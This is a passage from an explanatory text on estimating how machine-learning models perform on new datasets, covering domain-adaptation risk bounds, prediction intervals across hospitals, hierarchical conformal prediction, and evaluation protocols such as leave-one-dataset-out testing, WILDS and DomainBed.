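The straight lines between old and new accuracies are regularities in past experiments, and nothing guarantees that the next dataset will follow one. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across sources, so it can't provide a guarantee either. A guarantee requires some further link between the sources. One approach is to measure how far apart two distributions are and use that distance to bound the change in risk. Another is to treat whole datasets as draws from a larger population of datasets.

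### Limiting the change in risk by a distance

The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(D, D′) = the maximum, over all events B, of |D(B) − D′(B)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. One possible event is that the model gets a scan wrong. Its probability is L(D) at the first hospital and L(D′) at the second, so

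|L(D) − L(D′)| ≤ TV(D, D′)

This is true for any model and any kind of shift, as long as risk means the error rate (the expected 0–1 loss). If the distance between the two hospitals were 0.06, the model's risk of 11% at the first could be at most 17% at the second.

Real distances are usually far larger, and a classifier that guesses where each scan came from can show this. Mix equal numbers of scans from the two hospitals, and let B be the set of scans that the classifier assigns to the first. Its accuracy is

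a = ½ D(B) + ½ (1 − D′(B)) = ½ + ½ (D(B) − D′(B))

So D(B) − D′(B) = 2a − 1, and the total variation distance is at least that large. If a classifier is 96% accurate, the distance is at least 0.92. The bound on the second hospital's risk is then at least 11% + 92% = 103%, which is uninformative because no risk can exceed 100%. If the distance were 0.06, no classifier could be right more than 53% of the time, but the network Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals was almost never wrong.

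A model can still do well when the distance is large, because total variation counts every difference between the sources, including those that don't affect the model's errors. If the second hospital printed its name in the corner of every scan and changed nothing else, the distance would be 1, but a model whose predictions didn't depend on that corner would do as well as before.

### The refinement and its missing term

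Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore restricted the distance to differences that matter to a given set H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers. For two-class problems, they take any two classifiers in H, measure how often the two disagree at each source, and define d as the largest change in that rate over all pairs. They also define λ as the lowest total error, L(D) + L(D′), that any single classifier in H can achieve. For every f in H,

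L(D′) ≤ L(D) + d + λ

The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves this lowest total. When f is wrong at the second hospital, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so f's risk there is at most h*'s risk plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most d higher than at the first hospital. At the first hospital, f and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their risks there. So f's risk at the second hospital is at most L(D) + d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s risks at the two hospitals.

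Estimating d requires only unlabelled scans, which is the main attraction. But λ depends on the correct labels at the second hospital, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labels to estimate it would have little need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they assumed λ was negligible because words of praise are positive whether the product is a book or a deep fryer. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it is much harder to judge whether one classifier could suit the labelling habits of two radiology departments.

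Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even a cleverer method can't do without λ unless it has labels from the new source or makes some other assumption. In a simplified version of their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The first source produces only odd multiples of 0.01, all labelled 0, and the second produces only even multiples, all labelled 1. No number has two labels, so this counts as covariate shift. If H contains only classifiers that split the line at one point, two of them disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly the same share of both sources, so d is tiny. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors on the first source and gets every input from the second wrong.

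The total variation distance in this example is 1 because the sources share no numbers. The refined distance is small only because the classifiers in H are too simple to separate the sources. The risk is now in λ, which nobody can measure without labels.

### What happens when researchers calculate the bounds

On the Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between two types of product by training a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. The distances were useful for comparison, since more distant types of product gave higher errors, but they were useless as guarantees. The distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was by itself well above one half, which is the risk of guessing by coin flip. Even that was an underestimate, because a better classifier might have separated the reviews more accurately.

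Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 bounds of this kind in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. None of the papers that proposed the bounds had calculated them in full. Most of the bounds contained λ or a similar term, and many were impractical to calculate for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson adapted the four most promising bounds and tested them on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, where each one gave an upper limit on the error rate that was above 100%.

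They got some of the bounds below 100% by reducing the penalty for the network's complexity. They first trained the network briefly on part of the data, so that the penalty depended only on how far its parameters moved after that. However, they also made the task unusually easy. The first source was one X-ray collection plus 20% of a second, and the new source was the rest of the second collection, so the training data already included every kind of image in the new source. They also treated the relative frequency of each kind of image at the two sources as known. A hospital that receives a model from elsewhere has neither advantage.

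Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, got much more informative bounds by considering only the model in use instead of every classifier in a set. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on scans from the first source and disagree with it on unlabelled scans from the second. The critic stands in for a worst case, in which its answers at the second hospital are the correct labels. If the critic's disagreement rises by at least as much between the hospitals as the model's true error does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

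L(D′) ≤ L(S) + rise in disagreement + sqrt((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n and m are the numbers of test scans from the first and second source. Suppose the critic disagrees with the team's model on 2% of scans at home and 15% at the second hospital, with 2,000 scans from each. For δ = 5%, the bound is 10.5% + 13% + 6.1%, or about 30%. The true risk of 17% is well below that, but a team could still use the figure to decide whether to proceed.

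Across 11 image benchmarks, a version of this bound was valid for 98.9% of the shifts, but it was 15 points from the true error on average. Two of the best earlier methods were off by about 7 points on average but underestimated the error for at least 70% of the shifts. These results exclude networks trained to make the two sources look alike, for which the bound was valid only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this because such training hides the differences that the critic relies on.

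Their title includes "almost" because the bound assumes that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's answers. They say that error under a shift can't be bounded without some assumption. The bound also depends on finding a good critic. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, the original training method can miss the most damaging critic even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement found a more damaging critic than the original method did in almost 80% of 130 cases. But with either method, the true error exceeded the bound more often than it should have when they required very high confidence.

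### Datasets as draws from a population

The alternative is to stop trying to measure the distance to one particular hospital and ask how much accuracy varies between hospitals in general. Suppose the team tests one finished model on several datasets. Its accuracy on dataset j is

A_j = μ + b_j + e_j

Here μ is the model's mean accuracy over the population of datasets. The term b_j is how much easier or harder source j is than the average, and its standard deviation across sources is τ. The last term, e_j, is the sampling error from testing on a limited number of examples. If the model's true accuracy at source j is p_j and the test has n_j examples, the variance of e_j is p_j(1 − p_j)/n_j.

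Only the sampling error, e_j, depends on the number of examples, and Hoeffding's inequality gives margins for this error alone. With a true accuracy near 82% and τ = 8 points, the difference between a result from 100 examples and μ has a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. Testing on 10,000 examples from the same source reduces this to 8.0, and further examples make almost no difference.

A single dataset gives no estimate of τ. We would expect 91% accuracy on one dataset if the model scored about 91% everywhere, but that result would also be unsurprising if the mean were 75% and τ were 16 points. Dividing the dataset into five parts and comparing the results doesn't help, because all five parts have the same b_j. The spread between the parts reflects only sampling error, and a team that mistakes it for the spread between hospitals will be far too confident.

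### A sixth dataset after five

Suppose the team tests its model, without retraining it, on five new datasets and gets accuracies of 91%, 84%, 78%, 88% and 69%. The mean is 82%. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 306, so the standard deviation is sqrt(306/4), or about 8.7 points. If each dataset had 500 examples, sampling error would explain very little of this spread, and the estimate of τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across datasets, would still be 8.6 points.

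*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) distinguishes between estimating the mean of such a population and describing the whole population. Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, and its random-effects version assumes that each study has its own true effect, much as each dataset here has its own true accuracy. The paper argues that researchers often report only the mean and omit the most important information.

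The difference is large here. A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

82 ± 2.78 × 8.7 / sqrt(5)

or about 71% to 93%. The multiplier 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the accuracy on a sixth dataset, is

82 ± 2.78 × 8.7 × sqrt(1 + 1/5)

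The 1 under the root accounts for the sixth dataset's deviation from the mean, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty about the mean. The interval runs from about 55% to 109%, but the upper limit is 100% in practice. After five tests with an average of 82%, the team can't rule out that the model will do little better than guessing at the next hospital.

With twenty datasets and the same spread, the margin would shrink from 27 points to 19. With infinitely many, it would still be 17 because the hospitals differ, whereas the width of the confidence interval for the mean would shrink to zero.

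A medical example shows how much the number of sources can matter, even for an average. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a test of a model for deep vein thrombosis on 10,014 patients from 12 studies. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times the actual number of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. If there had been no differences between the studies, the margin of error with 1,897 cases would have been only about 4%.

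*Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* recommends a prediction interval as the best summary of how consistently a medical model performs. It adds that the interval applies to new studies similar to those already included.

### How far to trust the interval

Five results are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 5 to 25 points. The t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty when every dataset is equally informative. Meta-analyses have to combine studies of different sizes, and the theory for that case is less settled. The interval that Higgins and colleagues proposed uses two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of studies. With five datasets, its multiplier would be 3.18, and the lower end would fall to about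 52%. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice an ad hoc modification, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for it.

When there are few studies, the standard intervals can contain the next result much less than 95% of the time, according to *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026). Newer methods also account for the uncertainty in the estimated spread. In simulations in Kronthaler and Held's *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025), these newer intervals usually reached 95% coverage with more than three studies.

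The bell curve assumption is harder to defend, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and a few hospitals with low accuracy may stretch the lower tail. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* covers choosing a scale on which results look more like a bell curve. One option is the logit, the logarithm of accuracy divided by the error rate. Doing the same calculation on that scale and converting back gives an interval from 45% to 97%. The upper end is now below 100%, but the lower end has dropped by ten points, and five results are too few to show which scale is right.

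### Two results that need no bell curve

Using only how the results rank avoids assumptions about the shape of the population. Datasets are exchangeable if they are equally likely to arrive in any order. If J + 1 datasets are exchangeable, each is equally likely to give the worst result. The probability that the next one gives a worse result than all J seen so far is therefore 1/(J + 1), or less if results can tie for worst.

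After one dataset this probability is a half, after five it is one in six, and after 19 it is 5%. By the same argument applied to both ends, the next result will lie between the lowest and highest of J earlier results with probability at least (J − 1)/(J + 1). *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* uses such intervals for results from 22 countries, which gives a probability of at least 21/23, or about 91%. For the five accuracies above, which range from 69% to 91%, the guaranteed probability is only two thirds.

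These probabilities are averages over the datasets that could have come first. They don't limit how bad performance on the next dataset might be, and if the first five happened to be easy, the chance of a new low is greater than one in six.

The other result is about how common failures are. The team has to define failure before it sees the results, for example as an accuracy below 65%. Suppose a share q of all datasets would fail. If the datasets are independent draws, the chance that none of J fails is (1 − q)^J. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failing share:

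q = 1 − 0.05^(1/J)

None of the five datasets falls below 65%, but up to 45% of the datasets in the population still could. If the team had set the limit at 70%, one of the five would have failed, and the exact binomial bound would have been about 66%. The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up when no dataset fails.

| Datasets tested | Margin of a 95% prediction interval, in standard deviations | Greatest chance that the next is worse than all of them | Upper bound on the failing share |
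|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 33% | 78% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 5% | 14% |
| 59 | 2.0 | 2% | 5% |

None of these figures depends on how many examples each dataset contains. Each dataset counts as one observation here, as each scan does in an ordinary test set, so a study with a million scans from five hospitals has a sample size of five.

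### Prediction sets for a new hospital

Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning about order to individual predictions. It returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with, say, 95% probability. To build the set, the method measures the model's errors on labelled examples outside its training set. It then includes every answer that, if correct, would make the model's error no larger than the 95th percentile of those errors.

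The ordinary version assumes that all the examples are exchangeable, which fails when they come from several hospitals. Patients at the same hospital resemble each other, so a patient from a new hospital can't be treated as another draw from the same pool, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, instead assume that the hospitals are exchangeable with each other and that the patients within each hospital are too.

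Their method gives each of K hospitals a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its patients, so that a large hospital counts no more than a small one. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the new hospital, whose unknown misses the method treats as infinitely large. With nine hospitals, this is 10% of the weight. A set with 95% coverage then has to allow for infinitely large misses, so it contains every possible answer. For a chest X-ray, it would be "pneumonia or no pneumonia". A useful 95% set requires at least 19 hospitals, as before, because the new hospital's weight can be at most 5%.

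Even then, the 95% is an average over hospitals, so the sets could always be right at 19 hospitals out of 20 and always wrong at the last. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter guarantee, under which there is, for example, a 95% probability that the sets cover at least 90% of the patients at a new hospital. The method finds the error margin that covers 90% of patients at each known hospital, then uses a value near the top of that list, which is the largest one when there are 19 hospitals. The sets tend to be too wide in practice, but a little information from the new hospital can shrink them. The paper also shows that no method of this kind can guarantee coverage at every particular hospital and still produce useful sets.

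*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a hospital already has a few labelled patients. The earlier method has to discard them. The new one uses half of them to adjust the model's predictions and the other half to help set the size of the prediction sets, and it keeps the guarantee. The proof assumes that the number of patients in a dataset is unrelated to what they are like. This could easily be false, because big teaching hospitals often treat sicker patients and publish bigger datasets.

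### Are datasets exchangeable?

All the results since the prediction interval depend on the next dataset being, in effect, another random draw from the same population. But researchers rarely draw datasets at random. They use ones that are public, already labelled and in a convenient format, and in medicine those tend to come from large hospitals with research staff. If the next dataset comes from a small rural clinic, the other hospitals' results don't justify the one-in-six limit.

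Datasets also share methods. Suppose one program labelled all five of the team's datasets, and the way it labels shifts the model's accuracy by the same amount on each. The team can't detect that shift from the five results, just as it can't estimate τ from five parts of one dataset. If the shift varies as much between labelling methods as accuracy varies between the five datasets, a prediction for a dataset labelled by a different method has a standard error of about 16 points, not the 10 that the team would calculate. Testing on more datasets labelled by the same program would not reveal the problem.

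A team can check whether the datasets are exchangeable, but the check is weak with so few of them. Suppose the 69% came from the only small clinic among the five. If the datasets were exchangeable, that clinic would have a one in five chance of scoring lowest, so its result is only weak evidence that the model does worse at small clinics. If two of the five were small clinics, the chance that both would score below all three large hospitals would be one in ten under the same assumption. Neither result would meet the usual 5% standard, so this check could miss a serious problem.

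The team can do better by choosing the hospitals at random from a list, such as all hospitals that take chest X-rays in a country. Random selection makes the chosen hospitals exchangeable by design, but only with others on the list, and only until their patients, machines or labelling practices change.

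## How to test a model across datasets

Suppose the team now has labelled scans from five hospitals, A to E. It has to decide which to train on and which to keep for testing, and that choice determines which claims the test scores can support.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

With datasets from five hospitals, one option is to train a separate model on each dataset and score every model on held-out examples from all five. The scores form a five-by-five table called a transfer matrix. The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out scores, and the other 20 cells show how well a model trained on one hospital's data works at another. The matrix shows which hospitals provide good training data and whether transfer between two hospitals works equally well in both directions.

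In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues built a matrix for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They trained the same standard detector on each of four datasets. COCO and Objects365 show everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K show streets for driving research. The scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on both the names and the positions of the boxes. Off the diagonal, where the training and test datasets differ, only classes that the two datasets share count.

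| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.286 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.275 |
| BDD100K | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.298 |

The paper's discussion of these figures sometimes swaps the training and test sets. The columns above follow the heading of the paper's table, which fits its abstract.

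In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, performance dropped sharply between dataset types in only one direction. Detectors trained on everyday scenes averaged 0.177 on streets, slightly better than the 0.158 average for detectors tested on the other dataset of the same type. Detectors trained on streets averaged only 0.039 on everyday scenes. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that transfer is fairly stable between datasets of the same type and drops substantially between types.

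Varied training data seems to matter more than a similar setting. The detector trained on BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow, scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, but the one trained on Cityscapes scored only 0.025 on BDD100K. A team that tested only one direction would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Small differences between cells mean less, because the shared classes vary from pair to pair and the study used only one detector design.

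### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A team with datasets from five hospitals, A to E, would normally train on more than one of them. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, it trains on A to D and tests on E, then trains on A, B, C and E and tests on D, and so on until it has left out each dataset once. This gives five models and five scores. The team can use the scores together to estimate how well the training procedure does at a new hospital when it has data from four similar ones.

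The team can use these five scores to calculate an approximate prediction interval for a sixth hospital. It is approximate because the calculation assumes one fixed model, whereas each score here comes from a different model, and any two of the models share most of their training data.

*Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) argues for LODO in detecting facial movements, such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the lips. Researchers in this field usually split the people in one dataset into groups, train on all groups but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each group. They compare methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

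Hinduja and colleagues repeated this on the BP4D+ dataset with four random divisions into three groups. The F1 for a typical movement varied between groups, with a 95% margin of ±0.065. The 17 published methods they list score between 0.627 and 0.668, so they argue that the ranking of these methods is largely indistinguishable from noise. That claim is too strong, because their margin describes one movement in one test group, while a published score averages twelve movements over several groups, which cancels out some of the noise. But they are right that a gain of 0.01 from a single random division is weak evidence.

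Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes the randomness of dividing people into groups, but the result still depends on which datasets exist. BP4D and BP4D+ come from overlapping teams of researchers, so when either is left out, a closely related dataset stays in the training data. A stricter test would leave out both together.

### Internal–external cross-validation

Medical statisticians use the same rotation as part of a larger procedure. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, describe the steps:

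1. The team builds its model on all the data.
2. It leaves out one cluster, such as a hospital, region or study, and repeats every step of the model building on the rest.
3. It tests the resulting model on the cluster it left out. It measures how well the model ranks patients and whether the predicted risks match the actual rates, with a confidence interval for each result.
4. It repeats this for every cluster and combines the results in a random-effects meta-analysis.

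Researchers did this for ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate, using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. The AUC in the left-out regions ranged from 0.75 to 0.77, with a combined estimate of 0.76. This is good evidence that the model-building procedure works consistently across the UK, but much weaker evidence about hospitals in another country, because all the data came from the UK. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models for cardiovascular risk, gives the same warning about care settings and populations missing from the data.

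The rotation can also help a team choose how to build a model. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a study that used data from 871,687 patients at 225 general practices in England to compare ways of predicting heart failure.

If the model does badly in one study, *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* suggests that the study's population may differ enough to justify excluding that study. This can be sensible, but it narrows the claim about where the model works. If the team drops hospital C because the model failed there, the remaining scores don't show how well the model works at hospitals like C, and leaving C out of the report would make the model look more reliable than it is.

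### Fixed held-out hospitals, cameras and years

A benchmark can also reserve the same sources for testing every time, instead of rotating them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets divided this way. Everyone trains on the same sources and tests on the same reserved ones, so the scores can be used to compare methods under one particular shift. The table shows five of the datasets.

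| Task | Sources kept for testing | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animals in wildlife photos | New cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Wheat heads in field photos | New countries | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
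| Completing computer code | New code projects | Accuracy on certain names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The usual way to measure such a drop is to compare a model's score on held-out examples from its training sources with its score on the new sources, but the new examples may simply be harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out wherever the training photos came from. For the wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the new sources, one trained without any data from those sources and one trained with some.

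Comparison with a model trained partly on the new dataset can greatly change how a drop in performance is interpreted. The first hospital's model had an error rate of 10.5% on that hospital's scans and 18% on the second hospital's, a difference of 7.5 points. If a model trained partly on the second hospital's scans still got 15% of them wrong, the mismatch between the hospitals would account for only 3 of those points.

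The performance drops in WILDS don't show how often distribution shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops. They left out several ways of dividing Amazon and Yelp reviews that produced only modest drops. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups didn't help, so distribution shift wasn't the cause.

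With a fixed division, unlike with rotation, a team can release the exact model it tested. But the team can't train that model on the test hospital's data, and it gets a result from only one new hospital. Researchers who repeatedly check their methods against the same public test hospital can also start adapting the methods to it, as with any other test set.

### Artificial changes and graded tests

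A team with only one dataset can alter its test examples, for instance by blurring the scans or erasing the word "PORTABLE", and compare the model's scores before and after. This stress test shows only how sensitive the model is to that change. If accuracy falls sharply when the word is erased, the team has found a shortcut and can fix it before approaching another hospital.

Passing one robustness test is weak evidence that a model will work on a new dataset. Koh and colleagues cite experiments in which models coped with artificial damage to images but not with a change of dataset. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently made them less robust on real satellite images.

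Laboratory scientists can sometimes produce real shifts in controlled steps. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, photographed mouse cells in which a fluorescent protein marked one of seven parts of the cell, and trained models to identify the marked part. One network had an error of 1.2% on new images from the same plates of cells and 1.5% on cells from other wells in those plates. Its error was between 5% and 8% on the two test sets from experiments repeated on other days, one of which also used a different microscope. A team could use a series of test sets like this to find roughly where its model starts to fail, which it couldn't learn from a single test set that differs greatly from the training data.

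### Choosing settings without the held-out dataset

These protocols lose their value if the team uses the test source to tune the model, because the team's choices then depend on the test results. For example, if the team tries 20 settings on hospital E and keeps the best, E no longer counts as a new hospital.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) measured how much this matters. Over the previous decade, researchers had proposed many training methods for coping with new sources, but had often not explained how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testing system with seven image benchmarks. One benchmark contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Using DomainBed, they trained 58,000 models with 14 methods, trying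 20 random settings for each method and test source, and repeated the whole study three times.

The study compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives the accuracy of plain training, which minimises the average error over the training examples. It also gives results on Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from source to source. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every training source.

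| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training, all seven benchmarks | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | 66.6% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Each training source, left out in turn | 63.2% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Examples from the test source | 68.7% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Using the test source to choose settings raised the average for plain training by 2.1 points over the next best way of choosing them, even though the training method was the same. On Colored MNIST, IRM clearly beat plain training only when both methods' settings were chosen using the test source. An unfair comparison, in which only IRM's settings were chosen that way, would show an even larger lead of 16 points.

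The other main finding was that plain training did about as well as the 13 special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that none beat it by more than one point on average, though in their table a method called CORAL led by 1.8 points when they chose settings by leaving out each training source in turn. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Switching to a larger network improved plain training by 3.7 points, more than any special method did.

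The safer conclusion is that a new method has to beat well-tuned plain training under the same rules, not that special methods are useless. Many special methods have settings that make them behave almost like plain training, which helps to explain the ties, and some of the benchmarks may not penalise shortcuts at all. In WILDS, the three special methods that Koh and colleagues tried clearly helped on only one dataset, where the aim was to classify comments fairly across demographic groups.

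Researchers disagree about the best legitimate way to choose settings. In DomainBed, held-out examples from the training sources worked better than leaving out whole sources, though more than half of that difference came from Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues used a validation set from separate sources, such as another group of cameras, and found that it worked at least as well as examples from the training sources. They suggest the results may differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many similar sources, while DomainBed has a few very different ones. A model that does well on one new camera will probably do well on another, but a model that does well on cartoons may not be the best one for photos.

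Whatever the team chooses, it should repeat the tuning inside each round of the rotation, so that only hospitals A to D can influence the settings when E is the test hospital. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* did this for its machine learning model with five clusters: Norway's four health regions and a group of private hospitals. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that information about the test source can still leak in through the range of settings researchers choose to search, and recommends evaluating on several test sources.

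### Overlapping datasets and mismatched labels

Public datasets often draw on the same websites or archives, so two datasets may share images. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) therefore examines the images' origins and overlap in its cross-dataset evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fixed a similar problem in a benchmark of rotated digits. Earlier researchers had made every source by rotating the same 1,000 digits, so a model had already been trained on each test digit at another angle.

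Two datasets can also use the same label name differently. Both might label "mildew", but one might have a box around each spot and the other a box around the whole affected area. The grape leaf study requires a shared class name for a comparison, but does not take it as evidence that the labels mean the same thing. It ran no cross-dataset test for one of its tasks because no second public dataset had compatible enough labels.

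Conversely, a detector can identify an object correctly but be marked wrong because the test dataset uses a different name for it. To estimate how much this lowers scores, Chakraborty and colleagues used a model that measures similarity of meaning to match each detector's labels to the nearest label in the test dataset. Scores on datasets other than the one a detector was trained on all rose, but only by 0.012 to 0.036. The detector trained on Cityscapes went from 0.015 to 0.030 on COCO, which is still close to zero, so different names explain little of its failure.

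### Base rates and thresholds

Even when two datasets define a condition identically, it can be common in one and rare in the other. Hinduja and colleagues give the share of images showing each of twelve facial movements in their five datasets. A dash means the dataset has no labels for that movement.

| Movement | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brow raised | 21.1% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 7.5% | – |
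| Outer brow raised | 17.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 10.5% | – |
| Brow lowered | 20.3% | 5.8% | 18.8% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Cheeks raised | 46.1% | 49.8% | 14.9% | 28.8% | 11.5% |
| Eyelids tightened | 54.9% | 66.3% | – | 36.9% | 7.0% |
| Upper lip raised | 59.4% | 64.8% | – | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| Lip corners pulled up | 56.2% | 57.9% | 23.5% | 26.4% | 14.2% |
| Dimples | 46.6% | 60.1% | – | 52.6% | – |
| Lip corners pulled down | 16.9% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 7.9% | – |
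| Chin raised | 34.3% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 25.4% | – |
| Lips tightened | 16.5% | 16.7% | – | 23.4% | – |
| Lips pressed together | 15.1% | 3.9% | – | 11.6% | – |

A raised upper lip is about 60 times as common in BP4D+ as in UNBC, a collection of recordings of people with shoulder pain. The F1 for this movement was 0.885 when Hinduja and colleagues left BP4D+ out of training and tested on it, but 0.036 when they did the same with UNBC.

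F1 can fall this way even if the model detects the condition as well as before. The hospital's pneumonia model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If half the patients have pneumonia, its F1 is 0.84. If only 5% have it, F1 is 0.43, and if 1% have it, F1 is 0.14, because most of the flags are false alarms. The AUC would be the same in all three cases. In the facial study, F1 was on average 0.19 lower on the left-out dataset than on the training sources, while AUC was only 0.03 lower.

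Comparing AUC and F1 helps to identify why a model does worse on a new dataset. If AUC holds up and F1 collapses, the model still ranks cases well, and the likely causes are a different base rate or a threshold in the wrong place. The fall in F1 still matters, because it can mean that a doctor receives mostly false alarms.

A threshold can fail even when the base rate stays the same. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2. The order of the patients doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The hospital could correct this with some of its own labelled scans, but the team would then have to report that the model was adjusted locally and how many labelled scans this took. Hinduja and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout and used no information from the left-out dataset, so their scores measure how the model performs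 without local adjustment.

### Pooled scores and the worst dataset

Calculating one AUC from all the predictions in a LODO rotation can understate how well the models rank patients within each dataset, because the predictions come from separately trained models whose scores may be on different scales. Suppose the model tested at hospital A gives every sick patient 0.4 and every healthy one 0.3, while the model tested at B gives them 0.8 and 0.7. Each model ranks the patients at its test hospital perfectly, with an AUC of 1. If the four groups are the same size, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the sick patients from A score below the healthy ones from B.

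Pooling can also make a model look better than it is when base rates differ, as it did for the pneumonia network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai scans. The team should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each dataset and report each one with the average. It should also name the dataset with the lowest AUC, since a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know how badly it might do. The lowest score is partly bad luck if the datasets are small, so the team should report the number of examples and a confidence interval for each score.

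An average can also hide poor performance on groups within a dataset. For product reviews in WILDS, average accuracy was 71.9%, but for a tenth of reviewers it was 53.8% or less. In the cell images, one network found 98.9% of the cells marked for one structure under the original conditions but only 68.4% under the different microscope, where it still found more than 97% of every other class. An average over all seven classes would have made this look like a small decline in every class.

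### The model that the team releases

After the rotation, the team usually trains a final model on all five hospitals and releases it. *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends using every patient's data for the final version. This is reasonable because a model trained on more varied data often does better, so the LODO scores may slightly understate the released model's performance.

But nobody has tested the final model on an unseen hospital, because it was trained on all five. The five scores belong to other models, and the final one may perform differently. The fifth hospital's data could introduce a new shortcut, or the last training run could turn out badly, as some of BERT's did when only the random seed changed. The LODO scores are evidence that the procedure tends to produce good models, but the team has to infer that the final model is one of them.

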